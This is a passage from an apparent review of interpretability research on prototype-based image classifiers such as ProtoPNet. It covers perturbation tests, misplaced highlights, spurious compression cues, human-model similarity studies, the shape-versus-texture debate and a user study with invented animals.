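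A viewer who understood one prototype could still misread the next. Four prototypes for the white pelican looked much the same to a person, but in one test photograph the first depended mostly on shape and contrast, two others on hue, and the last on texture. The same prototype can also match different photographs for different reasons. Shape was the most important feature overall for one prototype, yet some photographs scored highly on it because of their hue, texture or contrast. A correct general description of a prototype can therefore be wrong about a particular match.

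Nauta and colleagues found 93 pairs of prototypes from the same species whose embeddings were very close but not identical. Most of these pairs had similar importance scores.

### How far to trust the scores

Nauta and colleagues call some prototypes "misleading" based on their own judgement. They did not ask users, because they wanted to explain the model's similarity scores, not human perception. They picked the cases to illustrate their method and did not count how many of the 2,000 prototypes were ambiguous, so the cases show that such prototypes exist but not how common they are.

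The five changes partly overlap. Nauta and colleagues acknowledge that smoothing away texture can also soften an outline. The overlap matters most for the Spotted Catbird, where texture, contrast and shape all scored highly and a pattern of dots involves all three. The result for the red feet is more certain, because changing the hue does not alter the outline. Changing one feature at a time can also miss a feature the model uses if another feature makes up for its loss.

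A high importance score may partly reflect how close the match was before the feature was changed, because ProtoPNet's similarity score is more sensitive to distance when the match is close. Increasing the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the similarity score by about 0.61, while increasing it from 1.0 to 1.1 lowers the score by only about 0.05. Ranking the features of a single match is still safe, because a larger distance always means a lower similarity score.

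Nauta and colleagues also tried to show that the global scores hold for new photographs. They calculated the scores separately from the training and test sets, compared the averages with a statistical test, and reported very small p-values as confirmation that the averages did not differ. But small p-values are evidence of a difference. The test also compared only averages over all the prototypes, so it could not show whether each prototype kept its own score. Their inspection of the best-matching photographs is better support, although the inspectors knew what they expected to find.

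These tests also don't show where in the photograph a feature mattered. Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues (2023) point out in *Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* that the changes apply to the entire photograph. When the hue of the feet shifts, so does the hue of the water. The drop in score shows that hue mattered, but only the picture of the prototype suggests that it was the hue of the feet.

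### A feature that people hardly see

Colour, webbing and dots are all visible once someone points them out. In *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) gave ProtoPNet a feature that people barely notice, the faint traces left when JPEG compression discards detail to make an image file smaller. They chose 100 of the 200 bird species at random, compressed all the photographs of those species to a quality setting of 20 per cent, and left the rest unchanged. A collection assembled from several sources could end up like this by accident.

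After training, they took test photographs of the compressed species and compared two versions of each, one compressed in the same way and one not. The two versions look very similar to a person. In the examples they present, the best-matching prototype's score dropped sharply without the compression. The other scores did not shrink in proportion, and different prototypes often scored highest.

Removing the compression also lowered accuracy. Hoffmann and colleagues trained three versions of ProtoPNet, each built on a different standard network. These versions classified 80 to 82 per cent of test photographs correctly with the compression in place, but only 45 to 50 per cent with the original photographs. Half the species had the same photographs in both test sets, so the whole loss came from the other half, where accuracy must have dropped by roughly 63 to 72 percentage points.

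A similarity explanation from such a model would look normal. It would place a bird's head beside a stored head of the same species, and both would have traces of compression. Few people would think of file compression, whereas the viewers in the earlier calculations had the right feature on their list of candidates, even if they thought it unlikely. Seeing more examples of the same species would not help people find the feature, because every training photograph of that species has the traces.

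A perturbation test can only find features that somebody thinks to change. The test with five changes does not include compression, so it might also have missed the problem. Its denoising filter might have removed some of the compression traces, but the resulting drop in score would have counted as evidence for texture.

Hoffmann and colleagues built the link between compression and species into the data, so their result doesn't show how often such links arise in practice. They report accuracy on the full test set, but they illustrate the drop in similarity with selected examples and give no average. In a separate test, they added noise too faint for people to see, which made ProtoPNet match a stored picture of a bird's head to another bird's stomach.

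Once someone has identified the unwanted feature, breaking its link to the class is fairly easy. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed training photographs at random, regardless of species, the model's accuracy was 75 to 77 per cent on the compressed test set and 76 to 78 per cent on the original one. The similarity scores became less erratic but still did not fully agree between the compressed and original images. The researchers worry more about medical images than about birds, because people are less able to notice when a comparison of two scans makes no sense.

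### Highlights in the wrong place

Prototype displays usually mark the matching patch with a box or a coloured overlay, and viewers are likely to look for the shared feature inside it. To draw the box, ProtoPNet's software stretches the grid of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and marks the area with the highest values. This assumes that each cell of the grid depends only on the pixels beneath it. But every layer of a convolutional network combines neighbouring cells, so after many layers one cell may depend on the whole photograph.

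In *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) altered only the pixels outside the box to test whether the box contained everything that affected the score. For each test photograph, they took the best-matching prototype and used software to search, in 40 small steps, for the changes that would lower its score the most. ProtoPNet's score dropped by 23.7 per cent on average.

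They ran the same test on three related models. TesNet calculates similarity differently, ProtoPool shares prototypes between species, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. They also retrained all four models on photographs with random areas hidden. For some versions, they added a penalty if hiding everything outside the highlighted area changed a prototype's scores. The table compares the original models with the best retrained version of each. "Box shift" is the share of the old and new boxes' combined area that lies in only one box.

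| Model | Drop in score | Drop after retraining | Box shift | Box shift after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7% | 1.7% | 24.0% | 8.5% |
| TesNet | 3.4% | 0.1% | 16.0% | 9.0% |
| ProtoPool | 11.2% | 8.4% | 31.8% | 30.0% |
| ProtoTree | 6.5% | 1.7% | 27.7% | 20.7% |

Retraining nearly removed the effect on ProtoPNet's score without reducing its accuracy, but it helped ProtoPool only slightly. These figures describe a worst case, because the software searched for the most damaging changes. They show that pixels outside the box can affect the score, but they don't measure how much the background contributed to a typical match.

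Xu-Darme and colleagues tested whether the highlighted pixels were the ones that affected the score. They compared the stretched grid with methods that trace the score back through the network to individual pixels, and deleted the pixels that each method ranked highest, up to 2 per cent of the image. For ProtoTree's prototypes, the score kept on average 98 per cent of its value after the stretched grid's top pixels were deleted, compared with about 77 per cent for the most accurate tracing method. The gap was smaller for ProtoPNet on birds, probably because the photographs were cropped around the bird, so even a poor highlight was likely to land on it.

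A misplaced highlight can suggest a feature that the model did not use. With the stretched grid, 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes seemed to show background rather than a bird, compared with 0.5 per cent (a single prototype) with the tracing method. In one example, a viewer might conclude from the boxes that ProtoTree was comparing branches, although the bird also affected the score. Xu-Darme and colleagues also cite work by Gautam and colleagues in which imprecise highlights had the opposite effect, hiding a model's reliance on irrelevant marks in the images.

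More accurate highlights would mark the right place but still not show which feature the model used there. Xu-Darme and colleagues say they could not understand some matches even with perturbation tests.

### Whether newer prototype models do better

Elhadri and colleagues also list the misplaced highlight as an open problem in their 2025 review. Of the 53 papers they covered, 45 proposed methods and only three analysed existing ones. Some newer models show several patches for each prototype, but viewers still have to work out what the patches have in common. Software that describes images in words could name a shared feature, but its description might not match what the prototype model calculated. Elhadri and colleagues recommend perturbation tests as an alternative, because the result comes from the model's own score.

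PIP-Net, a model from 2023, has made some progress in reducing reliance on incidental properties such as brightness or compression. Its training software makes two altered copies of each photograph and rewards the network for assigning corresponding patches to the same prototype, which should discourage such reliance. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* (Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller, 2025) compared PIP-Net with ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, using 22 measures and four collections of images. On the group of measures that tested slight, simultaneous changes to brightness, contrast, saturation, hue, noise, compression and sharpness, PIP-Net's prototypes were the most stable.

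The prototypes were not much easier to interpret. In all the models, the same prototype tended to highlight different body parts in different photographs, and PIP-Net was only slightly more consistent. Schlinge and colleagues could often guess what a prototype meant from one picture, but the guess tended to fail when they compared that picture with the closest training example. Their versions of the models were less accurate than the published ones, and they gave PIP-Net a coarser grid than its designers had used, so the original PIP-Net may do better. They also made all the changes together, so their test cannot show which feature any prototype depended on.

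Other researchers have tried to make each prototype represent one body part. They measure this as purity, the share of a prototype's patches that overlap the same part. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) gives average purities of 0.44 for ProtoPNet and 0.13 for ProtoTree on birds. It describes a newer model in which a prototype that mixes heads with wings can be split in two. Splitting ten such prototypes raised their purity from 0.84 to 0.90 without reducing the model's accuracy. A viewer can then be more confident that a prototype represents heads, but still can't tell whether it matches them by colour or by outline.

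*LucidPPN* (2024) addresses that question more directly, using the colour-separating design that Elhadri and colleagues noted. For each prototype, it shows grey patches, a colour bar and coloured patches. A viewer could then see the red-footed prototype's colour separately from its form. The design would help less with the Spotted Catbird, where shape and texture both counted. *OPAL* (2026) adds that the approach needs a separate model to find the body parts first.

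Misplaced evidence may have become a bigger problem as designers have moved from convolutional networks to vision transformers. A transformer divides an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with all the others, so the embedding at the position of a bird's head can contain information about its wings or the background. Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested five transformer-based models by processing each highlighted region with all the other patches removed. Accuracy on birds dropped by 33 to 82 percentage points. Part of the drop may have occurred because the models had not trained on isolated regions, but retraining their final layers under the same conditions recovered only some of the loss.

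Tomczyk and colleagues also replaced a highlighted part with its average colour, which removes nearly everything a viewer could point to. The part still kept 75 to 95 per cent of its original evidence in existing models, compared with 3 per cent in a new model that processes every part separately. The new model's explanations also predicted the effect of removing a part much better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 (1 would be a perfect match) against at most 0.34 for the others. The new model was also more accurate on average, so correct highlights need not make a classifier worse. Its explanations still give one score for each part or pair of parts, without separating colour from shape or texture.

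High accuracy is no evidence that the displayed prototypes are informative. *Birds look like cars* (2025) describes a deliberately manipulated transformer model that identified bird species with 85 per cent accuracy although its prototypes were pictures of cars. Many of its predictions seemed to rely on colour and accidental correlations. The mismatch is obvious when the prototypes are cars, but manipulation would be harder to spot in another model the same researchers built, which had bird prototypes.

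Some designers aim instead for prototypes that look more like the input. The model in *Engram Memory Network* (2026) improved visual similarity by an average of 17 per cent over the best earlier model, according to two automatic measures that only approximate human judgement. *Engram Memory Network* acknowledges that asking people would have been the ideal test, but describes it as impractical on that scale. As with bird C in the earlier example, closer resemblance could make the feature harder to identify.

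## Comparing human and model judgements of similarity

Perturbation tests identify the features that change a model's score, but they don't measure how people judge similarity. Other researchers give people and a model the same images and compare how similar each judges the images to be. Viewers who assume that a model judges as they would (belief projection) are more likely to be right when the two sets of judgements agree.

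### Pairs and triplets

In the simplest design, people rate how alike the two images in each pair are, and researchers correlate these ratings with the model's similarity scores.

In a triplet task, a participant sees three images and picks the one least like the other two, without using a rating scale. To get the model's answer, researchers compare the three embeddings, find the most similar pair and take the remaining image. The third image provides context for comparing the other two. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair a tomato with milk, because both are food, when the third object is a table, but not when it is wine.

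Random guessing on a triplet would match a person's choice a third of the time. No model can match every answer, because people disagree with one another. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) gives the highest achievable score as about 67 per cent on a widely used set of triplets, for which Hebart and colleagues had collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 questions. A model that scores 60 per cent is therefore only about 7 points below the maximum.

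Neither design has people identify the feature the model used. Two judges can agree for different reasons, as the two versions of the model did about bird C. They can also disagree when the viewer sees what the model matched but thinks it unimportant. Poor agreement makes misreading likely, because the features that come to a viewer's mind will often predict the model's scores poorly, but it cannot show that a particular viewer inferred the wrong feature.

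### Ratings of prototype matches

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) applied the pair design to prototype explanations. They ran 19 online studies of visual explanations with 50 participants each. Five of the studies used bird photographs with ProtoPNet or ProtoTree.

The studies used two tasks. In the agreement task, participants saw a photograph with the network's prediction and the prototype matches behind it, and said how confident they were that the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they had to pick the correct prediction from four. For ProtoPNet they compared four sets of prototype matches, and for ProtoTree they made the last two decisions in the tree themselves. Kim and colleagues left out the species names so that participants could not use what they already knew about birds.

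In both tasks, participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matching region of the photograph, from 1 (not similar) to 4 (similar). According to the supplementary material for *HIVE*, the display hid the network's scores and, for ProtoPNet, showed the prototypes in random order, so that neither the scores nor the order would influence the ratings.

For ProtoTree, the correlation between ratings and scores was 0.06, close to zero. A coarse four-point scale and differences between raters both pull correlations towards zero, but only a great deal of such noise would reduce a strong correlation to 0.06. Misplaced highlights are another possible cause. Xu-Darme and colleagues found that the regions ProtoTree's software marks often have little effect on its score, so participants may have been rating the wrong part of the bird. Viewers would still be misinformed, but because of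 the display rather than because they and the model judge similarity differently.

ProtoPNet's scores are not on a common scale across photographs, so Kim and colleagues used rankings instead. They ranked the prototypes by the network's score, with 1 as the highest, and checked whether participants' average ratings followed that order. Perfect agreement would give a correlation of −1, because the ratings would fall steadily as the rank number rose. The correlations were −0.25 (p = 0.49) in the distinction task and −0.52 (p = 0.12) in the agreement task.

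Kim and colleagues take the lack of a significant negative correlation as a sign of a gap between ProtoPNet and people. This is weak evidence because the comparison appears to cover only ten items. Both p-values fit that number, and ProtoPNet has ten prototypes per species. With ten items, a negative correlation must be stronger than about −0.63 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. A study of this size would miss a true correlation of −0.5 about seven times in ten. The observed correlation of −0.52 is compatible with anything from strong agreement (about −0.87) to slight disagreement (about +0.16).

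The distinction task gives better evidence of a gap between human and model judgements. The network had classified every photograph in it correctly, so a viewer who judged similarity as the network did should usually have picked the right answer. Participants did so 54.5 per cent of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8 per cent with ProtoTree, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Some of these errors must come from the difficulty of weighing many matches by eye.

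With ProtoPNet, participants gave the matches for the species they chose an average rating of 2.9, against 2.0 or 2.1 for the species they rejected, so they were not answering at random. They seem to have understood that the most similar prototypes should determine their choice, although some may have chosen a species first and then rated its matches generously.

*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises the *HIVE* experiments for covering only two prototype methods and one collection of images, and argues that fine-grained ratings are an unreliable measure of opinion. Later researchers have nevertheless used the *HIVE* tasks to test new explanations.

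### The dimensions behind the choices

A correlation shows how much human and model judgements agree, but not which features produce the agreement. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024) inferred the properties that would explain triplet choices. They used 4.7 million human choices about pictures of 1,854 objects. For comparison, they calculated 20 million choices from VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier, using 24,102 pictures of the same objects.

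Their method describes each object by a short list of weights, one for each dimension. A dimension might turn out to be "animal" or "striped", but nobody names it in advance. The similarity of objects i and j is the sum of the products of their weights:

s(i, j) = xᵢ₁xⱼ₁ + xᵢ₂xⱼ₂ + …

The probability that i and j form the most similar pair, with k as the odd one out, is then:

P(i, j) = e^s(i, j) ÷ (e^s(i, j) + e^s(i, k) + e^s(j, k))

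Suppose there are only two dimensions, "animal" and "striped", and the objects are a tiger, a horse and a striped deckchair. Someone who cares mostly about what kind of thing an object is might have weights of (2, 1) for the tiger, (2, 0) for the horse and (0, 1) for the deckchair. The tiger and horse have a similarity of 4, the tiger and deckchair 1, and the horse and deckchair 0. The formula gives a 94 per cent chance that this person pairs the tiger with the horse. If the two dimensions swap weights, it gives the same chance of pairing the tiger with the deckchair.

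The software runs this calculation in reverse. It starts with 150 dimensions and random weights, then adjusts the weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible. It allows no negative weights, pushes most weights towards zero, and discards dimensions that matter for hardly any objects. This left 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

Two experts looked at the highest-scoring images for each dimension and judged whether the dimension was mainly about meaning (such as food), mainly visual (such as round or green), a mixture or unclear. They did not know which dimensions came from people. Most of the human dimensions were about meaning, while the network had a much larger share of visual and mixed dimensions. Mahner and colleagues found the same tendency in four other networks, though it was weaker in CLIP, which learned to match images with captions.

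Sorting dimensions in this way involves some judgement, and the raters worked in the researchers' own laboratory. They agreed on 82 per cent of the dimensions, and a third rater settled the rest. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) reports an attempt to automate a similar four-way classification with language models, but their labels matched the majority of human raters for only 52 per cent of dimensions.

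Many of the network's dimensions looked easy to interpret. Twelve people named them, and three checks supported the names. Saliency maps marked sensible regions, images generated to score highly on a dimension fitted its name, and changing a single property, such as recolouring a white toilet black, mostly moved the scores as expected.

In the direct comparison with people, the similarities from the two sets of dimensions had a correlation of only 0.55 across all pairs of objects. The best-matched individual dimensions reached 0.80, but even these differed in what they covered. One network dimension seemed to stand for animals and shared many of its most typical images with the human "animal" dimension. Yet some animals scored very low on it, while cages, mesh and various natural objects scored high. A dimension that seemed to stand for string also included other things, perhaps because they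 were thin and curved.

Anyone who names a dimension from its top images can make this mistake. The name "animal" may fit every picture in a short row of top images even though some animals score low and some cages score high. To find these counterexamples, the viewer has to search beyond the top images for pictures whose scores don't fit the name. Mahner and colleagues could do this because they had a human dimension to compare with the network's.

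They also tested which dimensions produced each choice by removing them one at a time and recalculating the probabilities. In a sizeable fraction of triplets, people and the network made the same choice because of different dimensions. Two people who saw the network pair a tiger with a horse could therefore both agree with the choice but be wrong about why the network made it.

### Texture or shape

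An older dispute is about whether image networks share the human preference for shape. For several years, the accepted answer was that they rely on texture instead.

That view owes much to Geirhos and colleagues (2019), who used software to combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a bear with the texture of a clock. They counted how often people and networks named the object matching the shape and how often they named the one matching the texture. Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) report in *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* that when people in these tests named one of the two objects, they chose the shape 96 per cent of the time, while ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, did so 22 per cent of the time.

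Critics have since found several faults in the images. The texture fills the background as well as the object, which gives it an advantage over shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background changes the scores, even though the shape stays the same. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, note that the borrowed textures also carry colour and pieces of outline. They also point out that participants answered by clicking on icons showing object silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

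Burgert and colleagues also object to forcing a choice between two features, because a network may classify an artificial picture by the more conspicuous feature and still depend on the other in ordinary photographs. They weakened one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They broke up shape by cutting photographs into a grid of tiles and shuffling them, reduced texture with a smoothing filter, and removed colour by converting the photographs to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of the same person's or network's accuracy on the original photographs.

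| | Shuffled, 3 by 3 tiles | Shuffled, 6 by 6 tiles | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| EfficientNet | 87.0 | 24.0 | 89.2 | 98.7 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three quarters of its accuracy when images were cut into small tiles and shuffled. A network that relied mainly on texture should lose little accuracy on this test, since each tile keeps its texture. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape, meaning the form of small parts, and that better training reduces this dependence. CLIP's results were close to those of people.

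The shuffling also creates artificial edges between tiles, which could confuse a network for reasons unrelated to shape. The smoothing filter reduces texture but doesn't remove it, so the test may understate how much texture matters. The results are also averages over many photographs, but Nauta and colleagues found that even prototypes of the same species can depend on different features.

In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in the older test images. Participants' answers agreed at 0.73 for shapes but only 0.29 for textures, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A test of preference between shape and texture means little if people cannot recognise one of them. The researchers' replacement test shows clean shapes and clean textures separately, and scores a network by how high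 it ranks the correct answer for each. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.77 on the old images and 0.49 on the new ones, where 0.5 is neutral.

Kim, Lee and colleagues also criticise the suppression test, saying that it does not fully account for fine texture. The two methods disagree about whether a standard network favours local shape or uses shape and texture about equally, but neither supports a strong general preference for texture. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) and *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) still report that standard networks favour texture, but both rely on images with conflicting cues, so many of the same objections may apply to them.

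The features a model relies on also depend on the subject of the images. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on medical images and on satellite or aerial images. Most of the medical models depended heavily on colour, and the satellite models depended on texture more than models for everyday photographs did. Someone who looks for a shared outline may therefore identify the feature the model used reasonably well in pictures of household objects, but badly in images of tissue samples or farmland.

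Systems that combine vision with language tend to favour shape. Gavrikov and colleagues tested models from 2023 and 2024 on the older conflicting images, and most of them chose the shape in 53 to 74 per cent of the answers that named either object. More recently, Kim, Lee and colleagues used their cleaner images and also found a preference for shape in every version they tested of OpenCLIP (an open counterpart of CLIP) and DINOv2 (which learned from images alone).

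Gavrikov and colleagues also changed how often models gave shape answers by rewording the question. For one model, the share of shape answers ranged from 49 to 72 per cent depending on the prompt, with little effect on accuracy. So the feature such a system uses can depend on how the user words the question, and a viewer who correctly identifies the feature behind one answer may be wrong about the next.

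### Newer models and training on human judgements

Current models still show limited agreement with people. *Aligned Machine* (2026) tests how often several multimodal embedding models, which place images and text in one space, agree with human judgements of similarity. The models agreed with people on 58.5 to 63.5 per cent of comparisons between images. Agreement was lower for comparisons between an image and a text, and lowest for comparisons between texts, where some models fell below 50 per cent. The image figures are based on only 100 comparisons, so each is uncertain by roughly ten percentage points, but the three kinds of comparison came in the same order for every model.

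When a model judges two texts to be similar, a viewer may assume that they share a meaning when the model responded to their wording. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports that people's ratings of how similar two texts were depended mainly on meaning, though form contributed separately. The similarity of the texts' embeddings correlated at only 0.417 with people's ratings of similarity in meaning.

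*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes some contrary evidence from Du and colleagues, who collected odd-one-out choices from ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 and extracted dimensions much as Mahner and colleagues did. These dimensions were easy to interpret and aligned strongly with the human ones. Training on language may therefore bring a model closer to people than training on image labels alone.

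Training on human judgements narrows the gap more directly. The human triplet choices cover too few images to retrain a large network safely, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, fitted a small adjustment to one network to make it imitate those choices. They used the adjusted network to label triplets from a much larger collection of photographs, trained other networks on those labels, and tested these networks on new human choices. The table shows how often the networks matched the majority answer, and how well people agreed with one another.

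| What the triplet tests | Before training | After training | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad differences between categories | 36.1–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine differences within a category | 46.0–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| The boundary of a category | 70.4–93.7% | up to 93.2% | 89.2% |

Networks can exceed the figure for people because a majority answer is steadier than any one person's. Before the training, the weakest network was barely better than chance on broad differences. It placed lizards near some plants and fruits because of their colour, texture or background. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most people pick the starfish as the odd one out from a fox, a starfish and a cat, while most vision models pick the cat because they give more weight to superficial features such as texture and background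 colour.

Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, two large multimodal models from 2025, did about as well as the better networks had done before their extra training, and clearly worse than the networks that received it. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained multimodal models on 66 dimensions derived from 4.7 million human choices. This training also improved the models' agreement with people, and they remained competitive on standard tests.

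The training improved the networks most on broad categories, where a viewer is most likely to notice a mismatch anyway, such as a lizard shown beside a plant. A display of similar birds depends on fine differences within a category, and on those the best network after training was no better than the best network before it.

Closer agreement between human and model judgements should make belief projection more reliable, but these researchers measured the models' choices and did not test whether people understood explanations better. The benefit would also depend on retraining the model that makes the predictions. If a designer used a human-aligned network only to find examples and left the original classifier unchanged, the examples would look more sensible to viewers but reflect less of what the classifier had used.

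## Experiments on what people infer from examples

Participants in the studies of ratings and odd-one-out choices did not have to name the feature a model had used. To test whether people name the right feature, researchers must already know which features the model uses. This is hard with photographs of birds, because colour, outline and background vary together. Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Do Users Benefit from Interpretable Vision?* by using images of animals they had invented.

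### Peeky and Stretchy

The software renders two animals, Peeky and Stretchy, each with four blocks for the spine and four for the legs. One pair of legs stays extended, while the other slides along the spine, inwards for a Peeky and outwards for a Stretchy. The position of the sliding pair is recorded as a number from 0 to 1. Peekies have values up to 0.52, and Stretchies have values of 0.48 or higher. Between 0.48 and 0.52, the animal is equally likely to be either, so a classifier may benefit from using other features.

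The researchers provided two. The animals range in colour from red to blue, and their blocks range in shape from cubes to spheres.

- Colour carried extra information. Where the leg positions overlapped, Stretchies were more often red and Peekies more often blue. Further from the overlap, colour gradually became random.
- Shape carried none. Clear Peekies mostly had cubic blocks and clear Stretchies mostly had round ones, but between 0.45 and 0.55, where a classifier could have used the help, shape was random.

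Background colour and posture varied independently of the animal.

Sixt and colleagues trained a network that labelled 96.7 per cent of test images correctly. To measure which properties the network used, they changed one property of an image, rendered the image again and compared the network's scores. This perturbation test isolates a single property better than the one Nauta and colleagues could run on photographs, because nothing else in the image changed.

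| Feature changed | Images whose label changed | Median change in score | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leg position | 41.7% | 2.49 | 0.93 |
| Animal colour | 7.1% | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Block shape | 3.9% | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Bending of the spine | 3.6% | 0.61 | 0.00 |
| Turning left or right | 3.5% | 0.67 | 0.00 |
| Background colour | 2.6% | 0.52 | 0.01 |

The last column gives the share of the score's variation explained by a straight-line relationship with the feature. It is high when changing the feature shifts the score in a predictable direction. On this basis, Sixt and colleagues counted leg position, colour and shape as relevant to the network, and background and posture as irrelevant.

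### Three displays

Each participant saw one of three displays of 50 images, all explaining the same network.

The grid arranged ordinary images in five columns by the network's score, from "very certain" Peeky through "unsure" to "very certain" Stretchy. The network gave images in the same column similar scores, so the grid is loosely a similarity explanation. Sixt and colleagues intended it as a simple baseline for more elaborate methods to beat.

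The concept display had ten rows of five images. Each row illustrated one "concept", a direction inside the network that software had found automatically, with the matching regions of the images highlighted. Viewers had to work out what the images in a row shared.

The counterfactual display showed altered versions of an image in each row. The network converts an image into a list of numbers, z, then uses a list of weights, w, to calculate its score. Adding a multiple of w to z changes the score by a known amount. Because this network can run backwards, the software could turn the new numbers into a picture of the altered animal.

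The researchers recruited people with academic degrees through Prolific, an online platform, and trained them with three videos and comprehension tests. Participants then judged whether each of five features was relevant to the system and justified each answer in a sentence or two. They earned a £0.40 bonus for each correct answer. The main study was completed by 240 people, but the researchers excluded 48 whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding of the task, leaving 192. An earlier study had tested the grid alone, with 43 people remaining after similar exclusions.

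The table gives the percentage of participants who judged each feature correctly. Guessing would give 50.

| Display | People | Legs | Colour | Shape | Background | Posture | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, first study | 43 | 86.0 | 48.8 | 74.4 | 86.0 | 72.1 | 73.4 |
| Grid, main study | 71 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
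| Concepts | 59 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

### Colour missed, shape noticed

With the grid, most people recognised that the legs mattered, but many missed the colour. The main study's result for colour, 59 per cent, is compatible with guessing, since the uncertainty range for a sample of 71 is about 47 to 70 per cent. The participants were paying attention, since 96 per cent of them correctly dismissed the background.

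In both studies, more people identified shape than colour, although the network relied more on colour. This is probably because the link between shape and animal was easier to see in the examples. In images with clear leg positions, cubes went with Peekies and spheres with Stretchies. Colour differed between the animals only in ambiguous images, and the columns on either side contained both red and blue animals.

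An earlier experiment with the same kind of animals had a similar result. *TWO4TWO* (Schuessler, Weiß and Sixt, 2021) showed 30 people a grid of 150 images, three times as many as in the later studies, and 43 per cent of them identified the colour bias. The data and the answer scale were different, so the comparison does not properly test whether more examples help, but it does suggest that showing many examples does not guarantee that people will identify the bias.

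The results for the concept display were far worse. Participants scored below 50 per cent on every feature, so they were not just guessing. About 81 per cent judged the irrelevant background relevant, and 68 per cent judged colour irrelevant. Of the three displays, this one is the most like a row of similar examples with no further explanation. But participants also had to interpret the highlighting, and the concepts were only weakly correlated with the network's score (between 0.21 and 0.34). Someone who correctly identified what a row had in common might still have learned little about how the network told the animals apart. The poor results therefore cannot be attributed to the rows of examples alone.

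Counterfactuals raised the score for colour to 82 per cent, and everyone who saw them identified the legs, but they lowered the score for the background from 96 to 79 per cent. Sixt and colleagues measured the altered images with another network and found that the background had changed by only 0.045, compared with 0.662 for leg position. Twenty-one participants mentioned seeing a change, and 12 of them concluded that the background was relevant. Over all five features, the difference between counterfactuals and the grid was not statistically significant. In unplanned comparisons of single features, the differences for legs, colour and background were significant after correction for multiple tests, but those for shape and posture were not.

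### Expecting every example to fit

The written justifications show how people reached some of the wrong answers. Many participants believed that a relevant feature must hold in every example. One who saw the grid rejected colour because both kinds of animal could be blue: "If the color was relevant peeky/stretchy would be in one color". Most people who reasoned this way missed the colour bias. Others thought in terms of likelihood, noting for instance that Peekies were more often blue but not always, and this helped them cope with exceptions.

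The mistake is understandable, because a single exception would rule out a feature if the network followed an all-or-nothing rule. But this network added up evidence from several features, so it could call a blue animal a Stretchy if its legs were far enough out to outweigh its colour. An example that breaks the pattern shows that the feature isn't decisive, but viewers took it to mean that the feature had no influence.

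The same expectation affected how participants interpreted the highlighted regions. Thirty-eight participants thought the system would highlight a relevant feature completely and consistently. One rejected leg position because the highlighting covered at least the whole animal, and they expected it to cover only the legs and the ends of the spine. Another correctly pointed out that highlighting an animal could indicate its colour, shape or rotation.

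The grid caused a different confusion. Fourteen participants had expected the network to find an image easy if they found it easy themselves, so they were puzzled that an animal with obvious legs could appear in the "unsure" column.

Some of the answers that Sixt and colleagues marked as wrong are defensible. Changing the block shape altered the label of 3.9 per cent of images, compared with 2.6 per cent for the background and 3.6 per cent for bending. By the median change in score, shape mattered less than bending or turning. Shape counts as relevant because its effect had a consistent direction, whereas turning an animal could raise or lower the score. The study asked participants only how relevant each feature was "for the system", so someone who answered that posture was relevant, as about 30 per cent did with the grid, may have been thinking of any effect on the score. The result for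 colour is more secure, because colour ranked above both shape and the irrelevant features on all three measures.

### A signal that nobody mentions

Participants who judge a list of features know which features to consider, but a developer inspecting a medical classifier may not know that it recognises a hospital's tag on the X-rays. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help people notice such a spurious signal, which predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it.

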